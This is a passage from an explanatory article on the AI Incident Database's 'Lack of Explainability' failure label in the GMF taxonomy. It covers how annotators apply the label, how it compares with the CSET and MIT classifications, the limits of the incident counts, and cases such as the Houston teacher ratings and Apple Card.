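# The "Lack of Explainability" Failure Label in the AI Incident Database

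## What the label means and where it comes from

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, is a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. Several groups have classified its incidents, each using its own scheme. One scheme, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), records the technical factors that probably contributed to each system's failure. "Lack of Explainability" is one of GMF's failure labels. Judging by its name alone, the label marks cases where nobody could give a good reason for what a system did.

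### The database

The AIID is modeled on the CVE Program in computer security, which gives each publicly known software vulnerability a single number so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. The AIID numbers AI incidents in the same way and files press articles and other documents under each number. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), who work on the database, wrote in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that it held more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports. The editors' working definition of an incident is "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system is implicated. An allegation or a near miss is therefore enough. Incident 8, for example, is about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

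Most of the material comes from media reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures, so the editors often do not know how the system worked. Paeth and colleagues point out that the developer has some of the missing facts and could in principle release them, while others are permanently lost, for example because the logs were inadequate or destroyed. These gaps are a bigger problem for a label about opacity than for most other labels, because an annotator who finds no explanation in a newspaper article still has to work out whether the system's operators had none or the reporter left it out.

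The record is also uneven. McGregor (2021) warned in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that most submitters came from the English-speaking world. Much of the early data came from staff at member organisations of the Partnership on AI, the coalition under which the database started, and McGregor gives this as a major reason companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon appear so often.

### Goals, methods and failures

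In the same post McGregor wrote that the AIID "does not offer one canonical source of truth" about incidents and would host several taxonomies side by side. According to the AIID's *List of taxonomies*, the people who contributed each taxonomy are responsible for it. Their classifications can differ considerably. The AIID's *Incident 30* page concerns robots at Tesla's factories and a missed production target. Software applying a risk classification from MIT assigned the incident to "Lack of capability or robustness", with AI as the main cause. On the same page, an annotator using a scheme by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) could not link the delay and losses to the robots' performance, and blamed management for misallocating resources. A GMF label is likewise one group's reading of an incident, and may appear beside a different one.

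Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor, both of the Responsible AI Collaborative, created GMF, and Pittaras maintains it. They released *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) as a preprint in November 2022 and presented it in February 2023 at SafeAI, a workshop at the AAAI conference in Washington. "Open source" here means that the facts come from public sources, not that the incidents involve open-source software. The work was motivated by the contrast between aviation, which has a long history of mandatory incident reporting with analysis, and AI, which had nothing like it. Because outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an AI incident, Pittaras and McGregor aimed to infer likely technical causes from expert knowledge and similar cases.

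The scheme consists of three lists:

- Goals: what the system was for. An example is "Face Recognition".
- Methods and technologies: how its developers built it. An example is "Transformer", the type of neural network behind most language models.
- Failure causes: the technical reasons it went wrong. An example is "Concept Drift", where a pattern that a model learned stops holding because the world has changed.

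The three lists are ordered by how much outsiders have to infer. Pittaras and McGregor say that the goals are nearly always known and the methods are often knowable, while the failure causes require expert analysis. Lack of Explainability is in the third list, which depends most on the annotator's judgement. The first annotators were machine learning and AI safety researchers and engineers, and Pittaras and McGregor mention plans to add people from philosophy, ethics and governance later. Those fields have long debated what an explanation is, so the choice of annotators could well have affected how they used this label.

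GMF also covers only technical failures. Paeth and colleagues note that the AIID includes many incidents in which an AI system did harm without failing technically, such as deepfakes, and they suggest not applying GMF to those. On a strict reading, an annotator who applies Lack of Explainability treats the missing reasons as a fault in the system and not only as bad conduct by the company that deployed it. The AIID's list of taxonomies describes GMF more loosely, as a scheme for "technological and process factors", and on that reading an organisation's failure to keep or give reasons might also count.

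Pittaras and McGregor's rule was that every label should have a short name, of about one to three words, and a description of up to about 30 words that would tell annotators exactly what it meant. Their paper does not describe Lack of Explainability, however, and the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines the fields that annotators fill in but not the individual labels. Pittaras and McGregor also put off arranging the labels into a hierarchy, so it is unclear from the published design whether Lack of Explainability is a special case of Lack of Transparency or something separate. There was no fixed set of labels at the start, and annotators could create new ones as they worked through incidents. If Lack of Explainability was created this way, its meaning may come from the first few incidents that somebody needed it for.

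This is a gap for anyone who has only the label's name. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) says definitions in new taxonomies should be "clear enough to resolve classification disputes". GMF is older than the policy, but the test is sensible, and the name "Lack of Explainability" doesn't meet it. Two people who disagree about whether a simple but secret scoring formula lacks explainability couldn't settle the question from the name alone. CSET, by contrast, put detailed annotation guidelines for its harm taxonomy on GitHub.

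### CSET's schemes and where opacity would fall in them

GMF and CSET's taxonomies are separate schemes with different purposes, but it is easy to mistake GMF for CSET's work. Both organisations' schemes appear on the AIID, McGregor worked on both GMF and the first CSET taxonomy, and the Japanese version of the AIID's *CSETv0* page opens with the description of GMF.

McGregor announced CSET's first taxonomy, now known as CSETv0, in July 2021. Its successor, CSETv1, is mainly about establishing harm. The AI Incident Database's CSETv1 page lists four elements that must all be present: an entity, a harm event or harm issue it experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. An annotator can check for these without having a view on the technical reason for the behaviour.

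CSETv0 is closer to GMF, because it has a field for causative factors within the AI system. On the English version of the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page the options, apart from "unknown/unclear", are these:

- Specification: the system's behaviour did not match the true intentions of its designer or operator.
- Robustness: the system operated unsafely because of its environment, or changes in it, or because of the inputs it received.
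- Assurance: people could not adequately monitor or control the system during operation.

In *AI Accidents*, a CSET brief, Arnold and Toner (2021) use the same three categories, which they credit to DeepMind's safety team, and place opacity under assurance. Their reasoning is roughly that engineers could often validate older automated systems by exhaustive testing or mathematical analysis, but modern AI systems have far too many possible states to test exhaustively, and checking a sample of decisions gives no confidence about extreme cases. The alternative is to find out why a system behaves as it does and predict its behaviour from that. The obstacle is the "black box" problem, which they note is also called interpretability or explainability. CSET's overview of AI safety similarly presents assurance as a matter of whether human operators can easily analyse and understand a system, and Rudner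 and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, introduce interpretability as a means to assurance.

Assurance is a much broader category than Lack of Explainability. Arnold and Toner illustrate it with hypothetical accidents, two of which show the difference. In one, software that distributes ambulances among New York's hospitals starts sending nearly all of them to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but do nothing, because the system's odd decisions have turned out well before. In the other, an autopilot banks hard on a faulty reading, and when the pilots pull back on the control wheel, a stabilisation feature dampens their inputs and the plane crashes. A usable explanation might have led the dispatchers to step in, but it would have done little for the pilots, who already wanted to override the system and could not. Both cases are assurance failures, but only the first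 looks like a candidate for Lack of Explainability.

The CSETv0 definition can also leave out explainability failures, because it covers only monitoring and control during operation. A loan applicant who asks a month later why the bank refused them may have a valid complaint about explainability, even if the bank's staff had the system under control the whole time. So the 16 incidents, out of roughly 100, that CSET's annotators classified under assurance can't be used as a count of unexplainable systems.

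### Explainability and transparency

GMF has a separate label, Lack of Transparency, which is among the most common known failures on the AIID's page, while Lack of Explainability does not appear there. Whether the better documented label can reasonably stand in for the other depends on what the two words mean, and usage varies. CSET treats explainability as another name for interpretability, by which it means research into why machine learning systems decide as they do and into building systems that people can easily follow. An early draft of the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, instead separated three ideas. Transparency was about whether a system's output is sufficient to evaluate compliance, explainability about whether people can easily understand how the model operates, and interpretability about whether they can use the output to make a meaningful decision.

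GMF's annotators do not have to follow either usage. The working definitions below are not from Pittaras and McGregor. *Explainability* is the ability to give usable reasons for a particular output. *Transparency* is access to information about the system, such as its code, its training data or the fact that it is in use.

An invented example shows how a system can have either transparency or explainability without the other. A city housing office uses software to rank applicants for flats, and one applicant drops from 12th place to 340th. Suppose the software is a large neural network, and the vendor has published its code, training data and parameters. The system is transparent because anyone can inspect it, but it lacks explainability because nobody at the office can tell her why she dropped. Now suppose the vendor keeps everything secret, but the software is a short points table, and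 the office tells her in a letter that she lost 40 points because her proof of income had expired. She knows nothing else about how the ranking works, so the system lacks transparency, but it is explainable because she has a reason she can act on by sending a new document.

In the second case, she has to trust that the reason in the letter is the real one. Outsiders can't check it without some access to the system, so explainability in practice often depends on transparency. The two problems still have different remedies. A court or regulator can order a vendor to disclose a points table, but a disclosure order can't produce an explanation that nobody has.

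GMF's annotators may not have drawn the line in the same place. Pittaras and McGregor mention Lack of Transparency only once in their paper, in an example of a failure with several causes. In that example, a system has "Distributional Bias" that people cannot correctly diagnose or fix because of the "Lack of Transparency" of the underlying model. This could mean that the developer would not let anyone inspect the model. It could equally mean that people inspected it and could not understand what they saw, which under the working definitions would usually be a lack of explainability. Some incidents with the transparency label may therefore be about explainability, and the label alone doesn't show which ones.

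### What "contributes" claims

The only official wording that governs the label is the definition of the field it goes in. The AIID defines a known technical failure as one which "almost certainly contributes to the AI system failure referenced in the incident", and a potential technical failure as one which "probably" does.

"Almost certainly" describes the annotator's confidence, and "contributes" describes the factor's role in the incident. An annotator can be almost certain that a factor played a small part, so high confidence doesn't mean that the factor caused the incident.

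When Paeth and colleagues say that something caused a harm, they mean that the harm would not have occurred without it. They apply this test to the AI system's behaviour as a whole, and even there they accept that the answer may be unattainable, since it depends on events that never took place. The same question about a single factor inside the system is presumably harder still. "Contributes" is a weaker claim. A factor can contribute to a failure without being enough to bring it about, and arguably even where the other factors would have been enough on their own. It is also usually one of several. The first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor's annotators worked through had an average of 3.78 failure causes each, and GMF has no field for how much each one mattered.

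The definition is also about the system's failure, which comes before any harm to a person. The wording is stronger in the paper, where failure causes are "technical reasons that lead to the emergence of real-world harms", and in the AIID's list of taxonomies, where GMF details the factors "producing an incident". The field definition is the safer guide because it is the statement annotators agree to when they choose a label. If an incident has Lack of Explainability as a known failure, the annotator was nearly sure that the absence of usable reasons played some part in the system going wrong. The label doesn't establish whether anyone would have been spared the harm if the reasons had been available.

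## How an annotator arrives at the label

Pittaras and McGregor published one procedure for all GMF labels, so an annotator should arrive at Lack of Explainability in the same way as at Concept Drift. They have annotators supplement press reports that lack detail with incidents that others have already labelled and with specialists' knowledge of similar systems.

### From the goal to the failure causes

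The annotator works through six steps:

1. Read the reports and choose the system's goal. This should take little speculation.
2. Retrieve past incidents with the same goal and look at their methods.
3. Collect expert knowledge that bears on the incident or on the retrieved ones.
4. Infer the system's likely methods from all of this.
5. Retrieve past incidents again, this time by method.
6. Infer the failure causes from the reports, the goal and methods already chosen, the failure labels on past incidents, and expert knowledge.

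Pittaras and McGregor write the fourth step as M | I, G, M_H, T, meaning the methods M given the incident I, its goal G, the methods M_H of the historical incidents and the technical community's knowledge T. Annotators make this judgement without calculating anything. The formula uses the notation of conditional probability to list what they should take into account.

Each step uses the results of earlier ones, so an early mistake can carry through to the end. In the invented housing office example, suppose the press reports only that the ranking software "uses AI". An annotator might guess that the software is a neural network when it is really a points table. The second search will then return incidents involving neural networks, and the annotator will choose among the failure causes associated with them, quite possibly including Lack of Explainability.

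### Incident 72

Pittaras and McGregor illustrate the procedure with a case from 2017. A Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself leaning against a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning". Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police suspected he was planning an attack with the bulldozer and arrested him, then released him hours later. One of the reports on file, The Verge's *Facebook apologizes after wrong translation sees Palestinian man arrested* (2017), includes an apology from a Facebook engineering manager and a statement that AI does all of the site's translation, but no technical cause.

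Other reports on the incident give more detail. Pittaras and McGregor highlight two passages, one about Facebook's recent switch to neural machine translation, which uses two types of neural network, and one about the many dialects that make Arabic hard for translation software. The goal, "Translation", is obvious. A search by goal brings up incident 59, about gender bias in Google Translate, and incident 216, in which a Chinese app translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur. The experts add what they know about translation models, including that they have problems with languages that have little training data and that machine learning systems tend to be biased. The annotator settles on two methods, "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning" (roughly, learning what words mean from the words around them), and two failure causes, "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data".

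The example has no opacity label. Large neural networks are the usual case of a system that people find hard to interpret, so using one does not by itself seem to trigger Lack of Explainability or Lack of Transparency. This is sensible, because a label applied to every neural network would only repeat information already in the list of methods. Still, this is a single example, and it may be incomplete. The figure leaves out comments and some interaction details, according to its caption, and it has only two failure causes, whereas incidents in the pilot averaged nearly four.

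The example also suggests how much past incidents can matter. None of the four highlighted passages mentions bias, but both retrieved incidents involve offensive or prejudiced translations. The passage about dialects supports Limited Training Data reasonably well, but Distributional Bias seems to come mostly from the retrieved incidents and the experts' general knowledge. That label may well be correct, but someone who read only the press reports on incident 72 would have had little reason to choose it.

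### Snippets, reasons and confidence

For each label, the annotator attaches one or more snippets, passages from the reports that justify the choice, and can add a comment explaining it. In their paper, Pittaras and McGregor want comments that let other people follow the annotator's reasoning, especially where a label took a lot of expertise to reach. On its website, the AI Incident Database puts slightly less weight on comments, asking for them only "if needed".

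Annotators will usually need to add comments when they apply Lack of Explainability, because it is hard to find a passage that proves an absence. Suppose one invented snippet says that a company's engineers admitted they could not work out why their software had rejected an applicant. That is good evidence for the label. In a second invented snippet, a reporter writes that the company "did not explain the decision". The company may have had no explanation, or it may have withheld one on its lawyers' advice. An annotator who uses the second snippet should write down why they think the company had no explanation. If the comment field is empty, a reader can't tell whether the annotator considered the question.

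The annotator then marks the label as known or potential. The paper defines known as "near-certain" and potential, more vaguely, as an "above-average" degree of certainty. The website's wording, "almost certainly" for known and "probably" for potential, is clearer. Annotators should base the choice on everything they have, including past incidents and expert knowledge, so they can mark a label as known even if no report states it directly.

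GMF has no level below "probably". An annotator who thinks there is a 30% chance that missing explanations contributed to a failure has no suitable field for that view, except perhaps a comment on another label. GMF also has no way to record that somebody looked into explainability and found no problem. If an incident doesn't have the label, the annotator may have rejected it, been unsure about it or never thought of it. CSET's guidance is more explicit about missing facts, at least for some fields. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, annotators should enter "unclear" if they lack the information to describe a system's tools and methods.

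Paeth and colleagues see the confidence levels as one of GMF's main strengths because they record uncertainty that editors and experts can revise later. For example, an editor could upgrade Lack of Explainability from potential to known if a company published an investigation showing that its engineers could not trace a decision, or downgrade or remove the label if an investigation found a simple, well-understood bug.

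The AIID's page suggests that annotators may find opacity easier to be sure about than other causes. Distributional Bias and Generalization Failure are among the five most common failures on both the known and potential lists, while Lack of Transparency is only on the known list. A possible reason is that an annotator can see directly that the public has no details about a system, but usually has to infer that its training data was biased. To meet the definition of a known failure, however, the annotator must be sure that the lack of information contributed to the failure, not just that information is missing.

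### The pilot

The pilot covered those first 41 incidents, 12.4% of the database at the time. The annotators, who worked at PhD level, gave each incident an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes. They marked 48.68% of all labels as known and 51.32% as potential. Pittaras and McGregor attribute the roughly even split to the limited technical information in the reports.

The labels for failure causes were probably less certain than those percentages suggest. The averages work out to about 304 labels, of which 148 were known. Roughly 49 were goals, which are nearly always known. If every goal was known, that leaves 99 known labels among the other 255, or about 39%. The paper doesn't separate methods from failure causes in that figure, but methods are supposed to be easier to establish, so the share for failure causes could be even lower.

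Annotating an incident took 20 to 30 minutes when the annotator also had to create new labels, and about 3 to 5 minutes when suitable labels already existed. A shared list is meant to save this time, but it also gives annotators a reason to settle for an existing label that is roughly right. If Lack of Transparency was on the list first, some annotators may have used it for cases that Lack of Explainability fit better. Three to five minutes is also little time to read several articles and decide whether anybody could have explained what a system did.

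When Paeth and colleagues wrote, 188 incidents had GMF labels, about a quarter of the database. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has applied any of the AIID's taxonomies to the full database. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) write in *From Incidents to Insights* that no incidents have "expert speculative labelling". If they mean GMF, this is a mistake, since the labels are searchable on the AIID's website. They worked from two tables, one of incidents and one of reports, which may be why they missed the classifications. Any count of incidents with the Lack of Explainability label covers only the annotated part of the database.

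### Where the procedure can go wrong

Suppose an annotator labels an incident about credit scoring and adds Lack of Explainability on thin evidence. The next annotator with a credit-scoring case retrieves that incident, sees the label and applies it too. After five such cases, credit-scoring systems seem to fail regularly for lack of explanations, although the pattern may rest on one person's judgement. Using past cases is reasonable when the reports contain so little, and credit-scoring models may really be hard to explain. But the later labels are not independent evidence for the pattern, and someone counting them can't easily tell which annotators were following an earlier label.

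The list of labels is open, but Pittaras and McGregor don't describe a routine for going back over earlier incidents when a new label appears. Some early incidents may therefore be missing the Lack of Explainability label only because they were annotated before it existed. The list also has no hierarchy, so an annotator can choose Lack of Explainability, Lack of Transparency or both, and a search for one will miss incidents that have only the other.

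The mistake most specific to this label is treating an uninformative report as evidence of an unexplainable system. Facebook apologised and was still investigating, and the article in The Verge doesn't explain why the software made the error. An annotator who read only that article might conclude that Facebook couldn't explain it. The passage about Arabic dialects, from another report on the same incident, suggests an ordinary but unconfirmed explanation. So the label an incident gets can depend on how many reports the database has and how many of them the annotator reads.

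Incidents that last for years are even harder to label. Paeth and colleagues point out that developers may change the model, the approach or the safeguards during that time, and each change can introduce new methods and new possible causes of failure. They give the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of an incident with unclear dates. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and it is unclear when the problematic parts of the algorithm came into use. GMF has no field for a system's version, so if officials could explain one version's decisions but not the next one's, the annotator would have to note that in a comment.

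These errors can spread beyond research on the database. The AIID's "Risk Checklists" feature also uses GMF to let users find past incidents by the goals, methods and failures of a system they are interested in. A doubtful label can therefore end up in somebody's list of risks for a new product.

### Do annotators agree?

No one has published figures for agreement between GMF annotators. Pittaras and McGregor report none for the pilot, and Paeth and colleagues report none in their later account. Pittaras and McGregor do suggest that a version of the data fit for research could require a minimum level of agreement, but the AIID's 2025 policy for new taxonomies doesn't set one.

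In the 2023 version of their paper, Pittaras and McGregor attribute disagreement between annotators to systems and failure causes that are "opaque, ambiguous and generally hard to diagnose". That is surely one source, but annotators could also disagree because the reports are poor or because they understand a label differently. Treating disagreement as a sign of opacity would be especially risky for Lack of Explainability, since confusion about what the label means would then count as evidence that the system was unexplainable. Pittaras and McGregor also planned to show new annotators the labels others had chosen. This may help annotators notice things they had missed, but it would tend to raise agreement whether or not the labels were right.

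Two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, followed by peer review and random quality checks. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but didn't eliminate it, partly because people bring different cultural and personal experiences to the work.

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) shows how much agreement annotators can reach with a different scheme. Two researchers sorted 874 AIID incidents into categories drawn from interviews with software developers. After two practice rounds of 50 incidents, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. None of their categories was about opacity. Developers mentioned interpretability in the interviews as something that makes failures harder to deal with, and the study lists it as a challenge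 for developers rather than a type of failure.

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a taxonomy of AI security incidents that is closer to GMF because its tags are also open. Three people tagged five incidents, and their average Jaccard index, the number of shared tags divided by the number of distinct tags used, was 0.71. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55.

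A similar score for GMF would not show how reliably annotators apply Lack of Explainability. Suppose two annotators both give an incident Distributional Bias, Limited Training Data and Concept Drift, and one of them adds Lack of Explainability. They share three of four labels, so their Jaccard index is 0.75, slightly above the average in that study, even though they disagree about whether explainability was a problem. Researchers would have to measure agreement on that label alone, using annotators who had not seen each other's choices.

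## Which incidents are tagged for opacity

The AIID publishes an exact count for Lack of Transparency, but for Lack of Explainability only enough to work out an upper limit. The AI Incident Database's GMF page lists the five most common values in each field. Among known failures these are:

- Generalization Failure: 68 incidents
- Unsafe Exposure or Access: 47
- Lack of Transparency: 42
- Distributional Bias: 39
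- Misinformation Generation Hazard: 36

The fifth most common potential failure, Underfitting, has 15 incidents. Lack of Explainability is on neither list, so annotators marked it as known in at most 36 incidents and as potential in at most 15, and possibly in far fewer. Readers can find the exact count and the incidents behind it by selecting the label in the "Classifications" tab of the AIID's search tool or by downloading a snapshot of the database.

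The Lack of Explainability and Lack of Transparency labels together cover between 42 and 78 incidents, because one incident can have both. The total is 42 if all 36 incidents with Lack of Explainability as a known failure also have Lack of Transparency, and 78 if none of them do.

Paeth and colleagues counted 188 incidents with GMF labels as of September 2024. If that is still roughly the total, Lack of Transparency is a known failure in about 22% of the labelled incidents. The database has grown a lot since then. It had more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025 (Hoffmann, 2025, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a CSET brief), and its incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

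GMF annotation does not seem to have kept up with the growth of the AI Incident Database. A November 2025 copy of the database's French GMF page and the July 2026 English version share 25 categories of counts, and the numbers are identical in all 25. If annotators had labelled many new incidents in those eight months, at least one count would probably have gone up. With 188 incidents out of about 1,600, GMF would now cover roughly 12% of the database.

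### Why the counts don't show how common opacity is

The 188 incidents were selected from a database that itself contains only a selection of AI failures. The share tagged for opacity, 42 of 188 or about a fifth, is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often opacity plays a part in AI failures in general.

Hoffmann warns that because the database relies on journalism, it contains too many incidents that grab attention or fit current debates, and probably too few less spectacular ones. This is likely to be a particular problem for incidents involving opacity. People can see a car crash even if no one can explain it, but someone given a low credit limit without an explanation often doesn't know there is anything to report.

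The editors' interests also affect which incidents enter the database. Atherton, who edits the AIID, describes noticing reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election and then working backwards through the local press, which produced a cluster of incidents from one small country. Atherton says such clusters don't measure how often harms occur.

The incidents with GMF labels also differ from the ones that editors are adding now. The most common known goals in GMF are Autonomous Driving (37 incidents), Face Recognition (24) and Chatbot (18). Atherton sorts the 148 incident numbers added between May and July 2026 into themes, and about half fall under scams, political influence operations, sexual imagery, and other misuse of people's identities or of synthetic media. Many of these probably involve no technical failure, so they may fall outside GMF. Only 13 of the 148 are in the two groups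 that cover automated decisions by institutions and harms in employment, pricing and profiling, where people seem most likely to complain that nobody gave them reasons. The share of incidents with an opacity label could therefore vary a great deal with the period an annotator worked through, even if AI systems were equally opaque throughout.

CSET had a similar problem with its harm taxonomy because its first sample of more than 200 incidents was not random. Hoffmann therefore checked the categories in the brief against 200 incidents drawn at random from the newer, larger database. GMF would need a similar check before anyone could extend its percentages to the rest of the AIID. Even then, the percentages would describe only reported incidents, and nobody knows how many failures go unreported.

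### Three disputed scores

Annotators have applied GMF to three incidents in which people challenged a number a system had given them. The AIID's pages for these incidents display the CSET and MIT classifications but not the GMF labels. The cases still show what an annotator would have to weigh before choosing Lack of Explainability.

The first incident took place in Houston, where the city's school district rated teachers from 2011 to 2015 with the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a product of the software company SAS Institute, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 96* page. A value-added model uses the growth in students' test scores to estimate how much their teacher contributed. Teachers alleged that their scores had contributed to dismissals and to decisions not to renew contracts, and that they couldn't verify the scores because the system was proprietary.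 In May 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers to proceed with their due-process claims, which allege that a public body took something from people without a fair procedure. The ruling did not establish that any score was wrong.

Houston is the clearest case of opacity among the three, but the opacity came at least partly from secrecy. Under the working definitions, the teachers lacked transparency because they couldn't get the information they needed to check the calculation. They may also have lacked explanations, since people who can't see a calculation often struggle to find out why their score fell. An annotator could defend either label or both. Choosing Lack of Explainability alone would require evidence that the district or SAS couldn't give reasons for a score, and the only report on file is a short court story from 2017.

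New York City also rated its teachers with a value-added model, but the dispute there was different. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 9* page, the city's education department released ratings of thousands of teachers after a legal fight over public-records requests, and news outlets published them in February 2012. Teachers, unions and analysts called the ratings imprecise and potentially misleading, citing large margins of error, small samples and apparent mistakes in matching students to teachers.

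The critics could make these objections because they knew a fair amount about the ratings and their uncertainty. Their complaint fits labels about data and accuracy, such as Limited Dataset, better than it fits an opacity label. A teacher might still not have known why their own rating was low, but that is not the main objection in the AIID's description.

An annotator who searched the six reports on incident 9 for a passage about missing explanations could pick a snippet about a different system. The reports date from 2004 to 2017. The earliest, about a maths teacher who fought an "unsatisfactory" rating from a principal, appears unrelated to the model. Another is about a lawsuit against New York State over the state's own evaluation system.

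### Apple Card and the regulator's findings

The third case began in November 2019, when the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, made the credit decisions. One of the reports on file, Quartz's *Goldman Sachs’ misguided World Cup predictions could provide clues* (2019), says that when his wife, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, called the bank, representatives told her that an algorithm had set her limit but couldn't explain why it had reached that result. Goldman did not answer Quartz's questions about how it set the limit, so Quartz could only guess that the bank used machine learning.

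Few snippets from press reports support the Lack of Explainability label better than this one, which describes a specific decision, a person who asked for a reason, and staff who did not have one.

The New York State Department of Financial Services then reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and ran a regression analysis on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of intentional discrimination against women by the bank, or of unlawful disparate impact, in which a policy that looks neutral produces unequal outcomes for a protected group. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Many of the couples who complained had assumed that shared finances entitled them to the same terms, but the spouses typically had different credit scores and histories.

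The department also asked the bank to explain its decisions on everyone who had complained to the department of discrimination. In each case the bank could identify the factors that had led to the decision, such as credit score, income, debt or missed payments, but the department criticised its customer service and lack of transparency, which it thought had caused confusion that the bank could have reduced. The law required lenders to give reasons when they refused credit, but not when they approved it with a low limit, so a customer in Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's position had no legal right to an explanation. The bank had also made account holders wait six months before they could appeal their terms, a rule it dropped within days of the complaints. Apple later added an explanation to its website of the data that the bank uses to set credit terms.

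So the bank could give reasons to a regulator, but its customer service staff couldn't give them to a customer. If it is enough that someone at the company can give the reasons, the case belongs under Lack of Transparency. If the person affected must be able to get them, an annotator could still choose Lack of Explainability, but the label would then describe the bank's customer service as much as its model.

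The department leaves some doubt about the bank's explanations because it lists the kinds of factors the bank identified but doesn't describe how the bank identified them. A lender can sometimes name the factors behind a decision without being able to tell how much each one mattered, which is the difficulty Quartz raised about machine learning. Still, the department's findings are considerably better evidence of what the bank could explain than one customer's phone call.

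### How the other schemes classify the three

The MIT and CSET classifications are visible for all three incidents, and they differ widely.

| | Houston teachers (96) | New York teachers (9) | Apple Card (92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT subdomain | 7.4, lack of transparency or interpretability | 7.3, lack of capability or robustness | 1.1, unfair discrimination and misrepresentation |
| CSETv0 type of failure | Specification | Unknown/unclear | Specification |
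| CSETv0 level of autonomy | Low | Medium | High |
| CSETv1 annotator's note | A statistical model, not AI | A statistical model, not AI | Gender bias led to financial harm |

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the software that assigns the MIT labels. It gives a language model the raw reports on an incident, and the model summarises them, assigns a risk domain and subdomain, and writes a short justification. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines subdomain 7.4 as difficulty in understanding or explaining how an AI system reaches its decisions, which can lead to mistrust, a lack of accountability and errors that nobody finds or fixes. This definition is closer to explainability, although the subdomain has "transparency" in its name. The software still assigned 7.4 to the Houston incident, where teachers complained about a proprietary system, so the label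 doesn't show whether a system was opaque because it was secret or because it was complex.

The label is also very rare. In a July 2026 copy of the page, the software had classified 988 incidents and put 261 of them in domain 7, which covers the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. Subdomain 7.3 accounts for 253 of those, so at most 8 incidents, less than 1% of all those classified, can have the 7.4 label. The comparable figure for Lack of Transparency in GMF is about 22%.

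Most of this gap probably comes from how the schemes assign labels. The software assigns only one subdomain to each incident, while GMF annotators can list as many failure causes as they think apply. In the Apple Card incident, the software assigned discrimination, so it could not also record that customers couldn't get an explanation. The MIT classifications also cover many scams and deepfakes, for which opacity is rarely the main issue.

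Sidhu and colleagues also distinguish schemes that classify why an incident occurred, such as GMF, from schemes that classify what harm it caused, such as MIT's domains. By that account, a 7.4 label describes an incident's harm rather than its cause. In practice the division is blurry, because MIT's categories include both discrimination, which is a harm, and lack of capability, which sounds much more like a cause, and the software has to choose between them.

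There is little evidence on how accurately the software uses 7.4. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on 10 incidents. The models that agreed with the reviewers on subdomains less often than the reviewers agreed with each other fell short by about one incident. But only two of the 10 incidents were from domain 7, where almost everything is in 7.3, so the sample may not have included any 7.4 cases. The update describes a plan to reclassify the whole database and suggests that a future version could score how relevant every category is instead of choosing one. This would make secondary problems, like the missing explanations in the Apple Card case, easier to find.

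CSET's annotators did not classify any of the three incidents as assurance failures, the type that would include opacity. They also entered "Yes" for public-sector deployment in the New York incident but "No" in the Houston one. The Houston entry looks like a mistake, since both cities were rating teachers in public schools.

The notes that the teacher models are statistics and not AI have a larger effect, because on that reading neither school case counts as AI harm under CSETv1. GMF's annotators evidently took a broader view, since they applied the scheme to both cases. Across the database, they marked Regression as a potential technology in 24 incidents and Conditional Logic (roughly, if-then rules) in 20. Simple methods like these are often easy to explain once someone discloses them. If some of the incidents labeled Lack of Explainability involve such methods, the label may partly reflect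 secrecy.

The CSETv1 note on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 92* page presents gender bias in Apple Card's rates and credit limits as fact. The regulator found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, although it cautioned that credit scores can reflect past discrimination even when lenders follow the law. Five of the six reports on file are from 2019, before the investigation ended, and none of the six is the regulator's own report.

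## Whether opacity can be a cause of failure

GMF lists Lack of Explainability alongside faults such as Limited Training Data. One objection is that opacity can't cause a wrong output. Poor training data makes a model produce poor outputs, but a missing explanation doesn't seem to. A model that nobody can explain may be right nearly all the time, and a points table that everybody understands may be badly wrong.

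No published critique seems to address the label itself. Of the critics discussed below, only Richards and colleagues comment on having experts infer technical causes from AIID reports. The others write about incident databases in general, disclosure law or the philosophy of science, and their arguments apply to GMF only by extension.

### Would an explanation have prevented the harm?

Philosophers of science have a version of this objection. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes a view on which people can establish that a black box is reliable without understanding how it works. It also cites Sullivan's argument that scientific understanding is limited by "link uncertainty" (roughly, doubt about how a model relates to the thing it models) and not by opacity as such. If these views are right, opacity on its own is not a fault. But these views concern whether to trust a system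 in general, whereas GMF's annotators start from a case where something has already gone wrong.

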